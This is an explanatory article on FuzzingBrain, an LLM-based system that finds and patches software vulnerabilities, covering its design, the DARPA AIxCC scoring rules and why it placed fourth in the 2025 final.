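# FuzzingBrain: an AI system for finding and patching software vulnerabilities

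## The competition, the team and its fourth place

FuzzingBrain is a program that searches other software for security flaws and writes repairs for them, with no human help while it runs. Jeff Huang of Texas A&M University led the team that built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. Seven such programs, which the contest called cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), reached the final in 2025, and FuzzingBrain came fourth. It relies mainly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It sends them source code, and they write inputs meant to crash the software. A conventional testing tool called a fuzzer runs alongside. When an input causes a crash, FuzzingBrain prompts the models for a fix and tests the result.

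The team entered under the name all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain and describes its system in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Six of the paper's eight authors worked at Texas A&M; the others were Heqing Huang of City University of Hong Kong and Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London. A year earlier, *Texas A&M team advances to DARPA AIxCC finals* (Texas A&M University, 2024) listed a smaller team: Jeff Huang, the students Ze Sheng and Neha Manghnani, Heqing Huang and an unnamed industry expert. Language models wrote more than 90% of FuzzingBrain's code, which sped up the work but, the team admits, made debugging much harder. Trail of Bits, a rival finalist, ranked FuzzingBrain the most "AI-forward" of the seven systems in *AIxCC finals*, a comparison it published just before the results.

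### One bug, from fuzzing to patch

Suppose an image library written in C can read a caption stored inside a picture file. The first byte of the caption field gives the caption's length. The library sets aside 64 bytes of memory, then copies in as many bytes as the stated length without checking that they fit. A 20-byte caption loads normally, but if the stated length is 200, the library writes 136 bytes past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever data is there. An attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take over the program.

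Fuzzing is the standard automatic way to look for such bugs. A fuzzer takes a corpus of sample files, changes bytes in them, runs the library on the results and repeats this very quickly. When a changed file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and keeps changing it. A library cannot run on its own, so the fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one part of the library, here the function that loads pictures. A program that has overwritten 136 bytes of its own memory does not always crash, so the fuzzer also needs a sanitizer. This is checking code, added when the library is built, that stops the program at the first out-of-bounds write and reports the type and location of the fault.

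A proof of vulnerability, or POV, is an input that triggers a sanitizer error through a harness. The picture file that declares a 200-byte caption is one, and the patch for this bug is a line that rejects captions longer than 64 bytes. The rules of the final, in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), were slightly looser. They counted any crash, with or without a sanitizer, if the organisers could reproduce it and the fault lay in the project's code rather than in the harness.

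The same bug could appear in the contest in different ways. In a delta scan, the system received the library and one change to it, such as the commit that introduced captions, and had to find flaws that the change created or exposed. The faulty code could be older than the change. If the caption reader had been in the library for years but disabled by a setting, and the change enabled it, the bug would count because no input could have triggered it before. In a full scan, the system received the whole library and no hint about where to look. During either kind of task, the organisers could also send a SARIF report, an alert in the standard format that code-scanning tools use. The report might describe a buffer overflow at a particular line of the caption function, and the system had to judge whether the report was true or false. These reports came without a POV, and 5 of the 13 in the final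 were false.

### The final round

DARPA had run a contest of this type before, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which automatic systems attacked and defended purpose-built programs. AIxCC used real open-source projects in C and Java and supplied commercial language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about its final, drawing on the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. Its authors had ties to the contest: they include Jeff Huang and two of his teammates; researchers at Georgia Tech, the home of the winning team; and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the contest's organisers.

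The semifinal cut 42 teams to seven in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) awarded each $2 million. Three unscored rehearsal rounds followed in April, May and June 2025. In its guide, DARPA scheduled the scored round for 26 June, and the round was under way by early July. It lasted 142.7 hours, almost six days. Teams lost access to their cloud accounts when it began, and each system had to receive its tasks, find flaws, test patches and submit everything by itself.

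Each team could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on language models during the round. Submissions made after a system exceeded either budget would not count towards its score. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each gave every team $50,000 in model credits to develop their systems for the final, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

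Sheng and colleagues count 60 challenges, but Zhang and colleagues count 53, as does the contest's programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Five of the 53 had no harnesses and carried no points, so 48 counted towards the ranking (32 delta scans and 16 full scans). The organisers' records are a better authority than the team's figure of 60.

Those 48 challenges contained 63 seeded vulnerabilities (flaws the organisers had added to the code), 40 in C and 23 in Java. Carney's slides gave 70 known flaws, a number DARPA later corrected. The organisers wrote most of the seeded flaws by hand, inspired by old bugs, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. Some challenges had no seeded flaws and were included only for finding zero-days, real flaws still unknown to the maintainers. The projects ranged from libexif, with 16,000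 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million.

### How the points worked

The organisers set the points by how much each result would help the people who maintain a project. A POV was worth 2 points, a patch 6 and a correct verdict on a SARIF report 1. Each of these shrank with time, by the factor

t = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × window)

The submission window was six hours for a delta scan and twelve for a full scan. An immediate submission earned full points, and one made at the last minute earned half. For a SARIF report, the time was counted from when the report arrived.

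A system could earn more by submitting a bundle, a statement that a POV, a patch or a SARIF report concern the same vulnerability. Its value was

bundle = ± [0.5 × (POV score + patch score) + 1 for a POV–SARIF match + 2 for a patch–SARIF match]

The first term applied only if the bundle held both a POV and a patch. The sign was negative if any pairing was wrong and positive otherwise. A complete bundle submitted instantly could earn 7 points where a SARIF report existed and 4 where none did, and a bundle with a wrong pairing could lose as many.

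Finally, the organisers multiplied the sum for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of accurate submissions among those counted as accurate or inaccurate in that challenge. Because of the fourth power, occasional errors barely reduce the score, while frequent ones reduce it sharply. A system that is right 90% of the time loses 0.01% of its score. At 50% it loses 6%, at 40% it loses 13%, and below that the loss grows quickly.

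In a six-hour delta scan, a system that submits a POV for the caption bug after 20 minutes, when t is 0.972, earns 1.94 points. If it submits a working patch at 40 minutes, when t is 0.944, it earns another 5.67. Bundling the two correctly adds half their sum, 3.81. With no errors, the multiplier is 1 and the challenge yields 11.42 points. If the system had first sent four patches that did not stop the crash, only three of its seven submissions would be accurate, so r would be 3/7, the multiplier would fall to 0.893, and the score would drop to about 10.20. The four bad patches would lower the score by 1.2 points, far less than the good patch earned, so a team that expected its fifth attempt to work had good reason to keep trying.

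A second working POV for the same flaw did not affect a system's accuracy, but a second working patch usually lowered it. The organisers credited only the smallest set of patches that covered all the flaws a system had fixed, and marked the rest inaccurate. Patches that built but failed the project's functional tests counted neither for nor against a system, since the organisers reasoned that human developers also revise their fixes after a failed test run.

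To score, a patch had to apply cleanly, build, pass those tests and stop every known POV for the flaw, including those written by other teams and the organisers. A patch for the caption bug that rejected only the value 200 would stop the system's own POV but fail against a rival's file that declared 180 bytes. Unlike in the semifinal, a system could also submit a patch without a POV of its own, which gave it some chance of scoring if it could repair a flaw it had failed to trigger.

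### Fourth place

DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025 at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. Together, the seven systems had found 54 of the 63 seeded vulnerabilities and patched 43. Zhang and colleagues report the scores and spending below.

| Team | Final score | Cloud computing | Language models | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | $4 million |
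| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | $1.5 million |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | none |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | none |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | none |

Huang's team had won $2 million in the semifinal but received no prize money for its placing in the final, where only the top three teams did. It also received two honorary awards, one for being the first team to find a real-world flaw in C code and one for scoring within five minutes of receiving a task.

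FuzzingBrain was expensive for its score. Trail of Bits (2025) put the system's spending at $490 per point, against $263 for Team Atlanta, $181 for Trail of Bits itself and $151 for Theori. FuzzingBrain used about three-quarters of its computing budget but only a quarter of its model budget, which is surprising for the most AI-driven entry. Its roughly 100 machines cost five times as much as the models.

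Part of the reason may be that FuzzingBrain did not score for the whole round. Sheng and colleagues write that it did very well for three days and submitted nothing after the fourth. They suspect a crash or a serious bug but cannot say which. The system produced gigabytes of logs within hours and kept most of them only on temporary cloud machines, so those logs were lost with the machines after the contest. DARPA's guide had urged teams not to rely on their cloud accounts for keeping logs. DARPA withheld access to those accounts for up to seven days after a round closed so that teams would forward their logs through the contest's own telemetry.

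The team surely lost points because of the stoppage, though nobody can now work out how many. Sixteen of the 63 seeded flaws arrived after the second of the round's seven phases. Twelve of those were in Wireshark, where the organisers wanted to test patching rather than discovery, so they planted mostly flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could reach. A system that just kept running could have scored points from them. Team Atlanta, which stayed active throughout, built most of its lead in these later phases.

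But the stoppage alone does not explain fourth place, because the systems ranked just above FuzzingBrain also stopped early. The telemetry shows no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third phase or from Theori's after the fourth, yet both finished more than 55 points ahead of FuzzingBrain.

The accuracy rule does not explain the fourth place either. Without any penalty, FuzzingBrain would have had 167.2 points, still 43 short of Theori's final score. Carney's scoreboard gives it 53.77% correct submissions, and the accuracy multiplier reduced its score by 13.5 points, or 8.1%. The reduction would have been under 5% if the errors had been spread evenly, but the organisers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, and many of the errors, mostly bad patches, came in bursts on one or two challenges.

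FuzzingBrain proved flaws about as well as Trail of Bits and Theori, which took second and third place, but it fell behind them in repairing flaws. Its POVs earned 52.3 points, against 52.4 for Trail of Bits and 54.3 for Theori. Its patches earned 68.8, while the other two teams' patches earned about 101 each. Its bundles earned 26.4, against 65.1 for Trail of Bits and 49.8 for Theori. Bundles get most of their value from the patches they contain, so the low bundle score largely reflects the shortfall in patches.

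## How FuzzingBrain finds vulnerabilities

FuzzingBrain matched the second- and third-placed systems on POV points with a simpler design than most rivals. It consists of four main programs, called services, and 23 scripts, called strategies. Each strategy is a different way of asking language models for a POV or a patch, and ten look for POVs. Shellphish's system, by comparison, had 53 components and a custom platform to coordinate them.

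### From one task to a hundred machines

The web service receives each task from the organisers. It builds the project with the tools of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and produces a separate test program for each combination of harness and sanitizer. C code is tested with three sanitizers. AddressSanitizer detects reads and writes outside the memory a program has set aside, MemorySanitizer detects the use of memory the program never filled, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects operations with no defined result in C, such as some integer overflows. Dropbear, a small SSH server, has 17 harnesses, so the three sanitizers give 51 test programs. Java projects use Jazzer, a fuzzer with its own checks.

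The web service distributes these programs among the worker services, which ran on about 100 virtual machines in the final, each with 32 to 192 processor cores. To limit network traffic, it sends a worker only the names of a harness and a sanitizer, and the worker rebuilds the test program itself. The worker then searches for POVs through that one harness and, when it finds a POV, starts on a patch. A static analysis service answers the workers' queries about the code's structure. The submission service collects their POVs and patches, discards duplicates and sends the rest to the organisers.

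Spreading the work this widely was fast but wasteful. In one practice round the system used up its OpenAI credits, and Sheng and colleagues traced much of the spending to workers that could not have produced a POV because their harnesses could not reach the flawed code. For the final, the team limited each worker to 60 minutes of model-based searching, or 45 if another worker had already found a POV in the same project. The team also switched off some of the sanitizers.

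Running so many processes at once also caused faults. In the second practice round, several strategies on one machine saved their inputs under the same file name. A failed input could overwrite a successful one before the system submitted it, so the organisers received many false POVs. Another time, the submission service froze after a few hours because parallel threads were blocking one another. Human programmers make both mistakes too, but the team had to find them in code it had mostly not written. In their DEF CON slides, Sheng and colleagues say the code was about 50,000 lines of Go and 50,000 of Python, generated largely with the AI code editor Cursor.

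### Asking a model for a crashing input

The simplest strategy works on delta scans. For the image library with the caption bug, the task might be the commit that introduced captions. The strategy sends a model the changed lines, the harness's source code and advice about the faults that the sanitizer can detect. The prompt states as fact that the commit introduces a vulnerability, and instructs the model to write a Python script that creates a file to trigger it. A script is more practical than raw bytes because it can calculate the lengths and checksums that many file formats require.

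The strategy runs the script and passes the resulting file to the harness once, with no fuzzing. If the sanitizer reports an error, the file is a POV. Otherwise the strategy sends the model the harness's output and a coverage record, and asks for another attempt. The coverage record lists the functions the file reached and the branches the program took, with three lines of code on either side. For example, the model's first file might declare a 200-byte caption but have a faulty picture header. The library would reject the file before reading the caption, and the coverage record would include the branch where that happened, so the model could correct the header in its next script.

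By default, a strategy gives each model five tries before moving to the next one on its list. The system also switches models when a company's service fails or refuses further requests. The team wrote its own software for this because existing tools broke down under the volume of requests in the contest. The POV strategies used Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Each strategy stops after 30 minutes unless the team sets another limit.

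Sheng and colleagues argue that the fallback also helps because different models are good at finding different kinds of flaw. Their tests give this little support, at least for delta scans. When they tried eight models on 19 such tasks, six of the models each produced POVs for 18 tasks, while GPT-4o did so for 12. Since most of the models missed only one task, a second model could add little, and the fallback was probably more useful for handling outages.

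A more advanced delta-scan strategy requests five files per try instead of one, or up to 125 across the five models if time permits. It adds the full source of every function that the commit changed, up to 2,000 lines each. It also works through a separate prompt for each class of weakness, such as buffer overflows or the use of freed memory. There are ten classes for C and 15 for Java, and the Java list includes command injection.

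This strategy also uses call paths, the chains of function calls that lead from the harness to a changed function. In the image library, one path might run from the picture loader to the metadata reader to the caption reader. The static analysis service supplies up to 20 paths, and for each one, the strategy prompts the model for an input that follows it. If all these attempts fail, a final prompt combines all the paths.

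These paths were hard to find in C code. The team translated each source file into an intermediate form used by compilers, then used a tool called SVF to find which functions call which. The translation worked for more than 95% of files in the projects the team tested, but SVF often took over an hour or ran out of memory. The team therefore trimmed large inputs and stopped the analysis after ten minutes. If SVF had not finished by then, the service returned nothing and the models worked without call paths. The analysis was easier for Java, where GitHub's CodeQL tool took under five minutes on typical projects.

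### Full scans

A full scan has no commit to narrow the search, so FuzzingBrain's six full-scan strategies first query the static analysis service for the functions that a harness can reach. This step typically cuts thousands of candidates to a manageable number. Models then rank the remaining functions by how likely they are to contain a flaw. The more elaborate strategies combine rankings from several models or use two methods to decide which functions are reachable.

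Even so, the team found that the search space remained enormous. Ranking can also cause the system to miss a flaw, because time may run out before it reaches a vulnerable function near the bottom of the list. The two remaining POV strategies cover special cases. One uses a SARIF report as a hint, and the other writes harnesses for the unscored challenges that had none.

### The fuzzer's part

The team kept conventional fuzzing to a minimum. Each worker runs libFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer, alongside the model-based strategies, and the two share a folder. If a model-written file doesn't cause a crash, it is added to libFuzzer's corpus. These files often come close to causing a crash. For example, if a model has written a valid picture with a 60-byte caption and the limit is 64, libFuzzer may only need to increase the length byte to trigger the overflow.

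The worker deletes any file more than ten minutes old because the strategies write so many that the folder would soon become unmanageable. Deleting by age takes almost no computing power but, unlike a fuzzer's usual trimming, can discard the only file that reaches some part of the code.

Other finalists used more extensive fuzzing. According to Zhang and colleagues, every other system shared useful inputs between its fuzzers, five started with files collected before the contest, and four added more fuzzers for C. FuzzingBrain did none of these things, and it stopped libFuzzer after at most half of the available time to free processors for other work. The team later concluded that it had probably missed POVs by relying on libFuzzer alone.

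### Removing duplicates

Many workers can find the same flaw, so the submission service compares each new POV with the earlier ones. It records the source file and line where the program crashed and treats two POVs with the same location as duplicates. One flaw can also cause crashes in different places, so when the locations differ, the service sends both crash reports to three models and discards the new POV if at least two classify it as a duplicate.

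Sheng and colleagues justify discarding duplicates by the accuracy multiplier, although working duplicates did not lower a system's accuracy. Submitting a duplicate could still lose up to 1 point, because the organisers scored only the last POV for each flaw and the time rule made later POVs worth less. But wrongly discarding a new flaw could lose up to 2 points for the POV, plus the points for bundling it with a patch. A wrong match by the three-model check could therefore lose more points than a correct match saved. The organisers had placed five overflows in one long function of shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy. The crash reports differed only by line number, which FuzzingBrain's location check could use to separate them, but models comparing such similar reports could easily have merged them.

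### What it found

In the practice rounds, the models produced nearly all of the POVs, and libFuzzer produced only one or two. These counts somewhat understate what a fuzzer can do, because the models usually succeeded within half an hour, which left libFuzzer little time to produce a POV first. The team lost its logs from the final, so there is no such breakdown for that round.

The organisers counted 35 POV submissions from FuzzingBrain in the final, of which 28, or 80%, were accurate. The team also reports 28 vulnerabilities, including six zero-days. The other seven submissions did not reproduce. The seven finalists together found 25 different zero-days. The table compares the systems, based on figures from Zhang and colleagues.

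| Team | Accurate POVs | POV points in C | POV points in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Theori | 34 | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

FuzzingBrain submitted its POVs quickly. The 28 POVs earned an average of 1.87 out of 2 possible points, about the same as Trail of Bits' and slightly more than Team Atlanta's. Under the time rule, that average corresponds to submission after 13% of the window, or about 48 minutes into a delta scan and 95 minutes into a full scan. According to the team's slides, almost all POVs and patches took under 20 minutes. Both figures can be correct if a few late POVs lowered the average score.

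FuzzingBrain was also much stronger in Java than in C, relative to its rivals. Only Theori earned more POV points in Java, but in C all its rivals except Lacrosse did.

### Models against a plain fuzzer

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws to see how much of the contest needed AI. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness known to expose a seeded flaw, and pooled the results of three runs. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. Java programs often expect highly structured input, such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing cleanly, and the sample files supplied with the Java projects were poorer.

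The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Several lay behind transformations such as URL encoding or compression. A random change to a compressed file usually just corrupts it, but a model can read the code that unpacks the file and write a script that compresses a harmful input correctly. But no system triggered either of two flaws in the download tool curl that required several steps of encryption or encoding, where one mistake by the model ruins the input.

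Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this advantage, and cite FuzzingBrain, Trail of Bits and Theori as examples. All three relied mostly on basic fuzzing and language models, yet each found several flaws that the plain fuzzer missed, so the models are the most likely source of the difference.

FuzzingBrain's Java results strongly support this. A POV was worth at most 2 points, so 29.7 points required at least 15 Java POVs. Even if all six of its zero-days were in Java, at least nine of those POVs were for seeded flaws, more than twice as many as the plain fuzzer found in Java. Theori's results also support this. Theori (2025) describes its system as the only one in the contest with a complete method for producing POVs without fuzzing or related techniques, and that system earned the most Java points. But it also ran fuzzers, so not every point can be attributed to the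 models.

The contest systems' advantage over the plain fuzzer may have come more from knowing which code had changed than from the models. Fifteen of the 22 extra flaws were in delta scans, where the systems could see the change and the plain fuzzer made no use of it. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection by looking at Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug, which used directed fuzzing, a technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code. Neither found a delta-scan flaw that every system without directed fuzzing had missed. So knowing what had changed probably helped most when a model could read the change and reason about it, although nobody has tested directed fuzzing alone on the same flaws.

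The two methods' contributions are also hard to separate because each feeds the other, but a later experiment gives some idea of them. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a redesigned version found 36 of the 40 seeded C flaws. It still found 35 without its general background fuzzer, but only 19 without the part in which models write inputs for particular suspected flaws and a second fuzzer varies the inputs that fail. The redesigned version used stronger models and received the right harness and sanitizer in advance, so the contributions may have been different in the system that competed.

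FuzzingBrain found fewer C flaws than the plain fuzzer. If at least 15 of its 28 POVs were in Java, at most 13 were in C, compared with the fuzzer's 30. (The V2 paper reports that the original system found 14 seeded C flaws, at least one more than the organisers' totals allow.) The stoppage after day four explains part of the gap, since 15 of the C flaws arrived after the second phase. But even if the fuzzer found all 15 of those, it must also have found at least 15 of the earlier 25, more C flaws than FuzzingBrain found in the whole final.

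The plain fuzzer had easier conditions because it did not have to choose a harness or manage dozens of tasks at once. 42-b3yond-6ug lacked these advantages but still earned more than twice FuzzingBrain's POV points in C, spending $1,100 on models. It built its search around fuzzing and used models mainly to write starting files. FuzzingBrain very likely lost points in C by neglecting fuzzing, though its heavy use of models helped it in Java.

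### The cost of switching off a sanitizer

AddressSanitizer had detected most flaws in the practice rounds, so for the final the team switched off UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer in every project and MemorySanitizer in projects with more than ten harnesses. In Dropbear, for example, this cut the number of test programs from 51 to 17.

Relying on AddressSanitizer alone was a reasonable risk for the seeded flaws, since 39 of the 40 C flaws in the V2 experiments were tested with it. The exception was an integer overflow in dav1d, a video decoder, which needed UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. An overflowing calculation can give a wrong number without any invalid memory access, and AddressSanitizer does not detect this. FuzzingBrain therefore could not have proved this flaw with any input. The same applied to four of the ten zero-days that the finalists found in C, all integer overflows reported by UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer.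 Three of those were in shadowsocks-libev.

Omitting the extra sanitizer was hardly worthwhile for dav1d and shadowsocks-libev. Each project had only one harness, so the sanitizer would have added just one test program per project, and FuzzingBrain finished the final with three-quarters of its model budget unspent. If the team had applied its MemorySanitizer rule to both sanitizers, FuzzingBrain would have covered these two projects while still saving work on the large ones.

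Using the right sanitizer did not guarantee success. Several teams ran UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer in the final, but Zhang and colleagues found that only Trail of Bits handled the dav1d flaw correctly. FuzzingBrain V2 later found the flaw in 48 minutes for $29, with that sanitizer selected in advance.

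## How FuzzingBrain writes and checks patches

A patch was worth three times as much as a POV, so FuzzingBrain's score depended heavily on patching. Thirteen of its 23 strategies write patches. Ten of these start from a POV and come in five pairs, each with one version for delta scans and one for full scans. The other three make up XPatch, which works without a POV.

### The patch loop

Suppose the caption reader in the image library calls a general routine to copy the bytes. The sanitizer reports the overflow inside the copying routine, where the bad write happens, but the mistake is in the caption reader, which never checked the length. A strategy must therefore first decide which functions to change. The basic version sends a model the crash report and the commit, and has it list every function that could be at fault. Sheng and colleagues consider this the most critical step because the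 quality of the patch depends on it.

The static analysis service supplies the full source code of each function on the list, and the model writes a new version. The strategy replaces the old function with it and runs the version-control tool Git to produce a diff, the file of changed lines that the contest required. The model therefore doesn't have to get line numbers right, as it would if it wrote the diff itself.

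The strategy then checks that the diff applies cleanly to the original code, that the project builds, that the POV no longer triggers a sanitizer error, and that the project's own tests pass, if there are any. If a check fails, the strategy sends the details to the model and asks for another version. For example, the model's first fix might compare the caption length with a constant that the file doesn't define. The build would fail, and the model could use the compiler's error message to correct the name. If one model runs out of attempts, the next takes over, as in the search for POVs.

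Each patch attempt required a full rebuild, which often took minutes, so the team ran three to five copies of every patching strategy in parallel. A single machine could run 20 to 30 processes on one flaw. This made an early patch more likely, but it could also produce extra working patches for the same flaw, which lowered the system's accuracy.

### Five ways to choose the functions

The five pairs of strategies differ mainly in how they choose functions and in what they send the model.

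| Family | Functions it rewrites | Extra information for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Those a model selects | The conversation from the POV search |
| Greedy | All those the commit changed | None |
| Hybrid | Both groups | None |
| Path-aware | Both groups | The path the program took when a patch failed |
| Knowledge-enhanced | Both groups | An earlier analysis of the flaw, and sample patches |

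The greedy family saves a step by not asking a model where the fault is. This works if the faulty code is in the commit, but not if the commit only exposes an older flaw. For example, if the commit only enabled an old caption reader containing the flaw, the reader would not be among the changed functions, and the greedy strategy would rewrite the wrong code. The hybrid family avoids this by also including functions that a model selects.

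After a patch fails, the path-aware family gives the model a record of the functions and branches that the program executed. It also prompts the model for functions that do not appear in the crash report. The knowledge-enhanced family reuses a model's first analysis from the POV search, presented as an expert's assessment. It adds sample patches for similar flaws from a catalogue that covers more than 40 types of weakness. The model can also request the source code of any other function.

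A full scan has no commit, so the models must choose which functions to patch from the crash report alone. Later work confirms that this is difficult. *Prism* (2026) describes a patching system that fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC vulnerabilities. For 21 of the 92, the function that needed the repair was missing from the crash report's list of active calls. The system fixed 13 of those 21 (62%), compared with 64 of the other 71 (90%). No comparable figures exist for FuzzingBrain's five families in the final, because the team lost its logs.

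### Patching without a POV

XPatch tries to repair flaws that FuzzingBrain has failed to trigger, because the rules still award points for those patches. It starts when half of the submission window has passed without a POV. By then the time factor is 0.75, so a patch can earn at most 4.5 of the original 6 points.

In a delta scan, XPatch sends a model the full source of every function that the commit changed. In a full scan, a model first scores every function reachable from the harness on how likely it is to contain a flaw, from 1 to 10. XPatch keeps those that score 7 or more, up to a default limit of five. For C, the scoring instructions focus on memory errors. For Java, one set of instructions covers unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), and another covers deliberately malicious code. The second set is sensible because Zhang and colleagues describe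 some of the seeded flaws as backdoors that a patch only had to delete.

XPatch has no POV to rerun, so it tests a patch by running libFuzzer on the patched program and rejects the patch if the program crashes. The team's paper describes a 60-second run as the only check. Zhang and colleagues describe a 25-second run and also list a step in which a model judges whether the patch fixes the flaw. Their account is more likely to match what ran in the final because they treated each team's submitted code as authoritative.

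The fuzzing run provides almost no evidence that a patch has removed the original flaw. XPatch starts only after libFuzzer and the models have failed to crash the unpatched program for hours, so the program would probably run for another minute without crashing even if the patch did nothing. The run can still catch a patch that introduces an obvious new crash.

XPatch was still worth the risk under the contest's rules. Bad patches reduced only the score of their own challenge, and a challenge without a POV usually had few or no points to lose. If one of three XPatches worked and there were no other submissions, the multiplier would be 0.80, and the challenge would yield up to 3.6 points. The tradeoff is much worse for a real maintainer, who has to review three patches, at least two of them useless, for a flaw that nobody has demonstrated.

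Other teams differed on whether to take this risk. Team Atlanta built a system that could write patches without POVs but chose not to submit any. The team credits Theori with three correct patches written without POVs. It is unknown how many of FuzzingBrain's scoring patches came from XPatch.

### Judging reports and linking results

FuzzingBrain accepts a SARIF report as true if a POV's crash report includes the file and lines named in the SARIF report, or if models find that the two descriptions match. Otherwise, it can ask three models to judge from the relevant code whether the report is likely to be true or false, and follow the majority. It sends undecided reports to the workers as hints, and a POV found that way settles whether the report is true.

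Zhang and colleagues found that the submitted system only ever sent the verdict "correct", although the team's paper implies that this process could produce either verdict. The system therefore could not earn points from the five false reports. The loss was minor, since 42-b3yond-6ug, which judged all 13 reports and got ten right, earned only 3.5 more SARIF points than FuzzingBrain.

Zhang and colleagues give FuzzingBrain's accuracy on these reports as 100% in their text but 87.5% in their table. The table lists seven submissions, which can't produce 87.5%. The system earned 6.2 SARIF points, with at most one point per verdict, so at least seven verdicts were right. The table's percentage would fit seven correct verdicts out of eight.

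To build bundles, the submission service labels each flaw with the crash location of its first POV. A patch written from that POV carries the same label, so the service can pair them without further analysis. This doesn't work for XPatch, which writes patches without a POV. Theori's system linked such patches to POVs it found later, but FuzzingBrain did not.

The service also has rules to limit surplus patches. It discards a patch if it differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten single-character edits, or if it arrives within three seconds of another patch for the same POV label. After that, it allows up to five ordinary patches for each flaw and three XPatches for each task. The XPatch limit is based on the assumption that a task contains a single flaw, but the shadowsocks-libev task contained five.

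### Fourteen good patches out of sixty

The organisers counted 60 patches from FuzzingBrain and judged 14 of them (23.3%) accurate, the same number that the team reports. The table is based on figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate patches | Correct bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 (83.8%) | 35 of 36 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 (79.2%) | 19 of 19 |
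| Theori | 63 | 20 (31.7%) | 17 of 19 |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 (23.3%) | 8 of 13 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 (100%) | 7 of 7 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 (75.0%) | 4 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 (33.3%) | 1 of 1 |

Sheng and colleagues found a serious bug in their patch checking after the final. FuzzingBrain's main services, written in Go, start separate Python processes to handle patching. One function call in the Python code was missing a parameter, so these processes crashed, and nothing reported the failure. The system therefore submitted many patches without running them against the known POVs. In a September 2025 blog post, the team nevertheless credited the system with "high precision through rigorous validation".

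Zhang and colleagues instead suspect that the bursts of bad patches arose because FuzzingBrain generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Four rival systems worked out the smallest set of patches that stopped all their known POVs and submitted only those. FuzzingBrain relied only on its text comparison, its three-second rule and its caps. The cap on patches applied separately to each crash location, so if the caption bug caused crashes in four places and the system failed to recognise them as one flaw, it could submit 20 patches for that flaw.

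Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. If FuzzingBrain had submitted five different working patches for every flaw, its accuracy would still have been only 20%, because the organisers would have credited one in five. So the low percentage alone doesn't show how many patches failed to stop a crash and how many were surplus. The bundles give some evidence that patches did fail. Of the eight incorrect bundles in the contest, five were FuzzingBrain's, and seven of the eight were wrong because the patch didn't work. At least four of FuzzingBrain's five must therefore have contained a failed patch.

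### What the bad patches cost

FuzzingBrain's Java bundles scored −1.1 points in total, even though its Java patches earned 23.5 points, which required at least four good patches. In the scoring formula published by AIxCC (2025), a failed patch is worth nothing, so bundling one with a working POV could lose at most 1 point. A correct bundle of a patch and a POV was worth up to 4 points. The system therefore lost far more points by missing correct bundles than by submitting incorrect ones. At most eight of its 14 accurate patches can have been in a correct bundle.

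Without the accuracy penalty, FuzzingBrain's 167.2 points would still have meant fourth place, but this calculation understates the damage from the broken check. The models also relied on the check to detect failed patches. Without it, they had no reason to try again, so flaws they could have fixed on the second or third attempt stayed unfixed.

Like FuzzingBrain, Trail of Bits had 28 accurate POVs, but it had 19 accurate patches to FuzzingBrain's 14. A patch submitted promptly earned about 5.5 points, and bundling it with its POV added about 3.7, so five more bundled patches would have earned FuzzingBrain about 46 points. With no accuracy penalty, its total would then have been about 213, just above Theori's 210.7 and enough for third place and $1.5 million. This rough estimate assumes that the models could have repaired five more of the flaws they had proved.

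Theori's result also suggests that FuzzingBrain's shortage of good patches hurt its score more than the penalty did. Theori's patches were nearly as inaccurate as FuzzingBrain's, and it lost 16.3 points to the multiplier, more than FuzzingBrain lost. But Theori had six more correct patches and nine more correct bundles.

### What a passing patch proves

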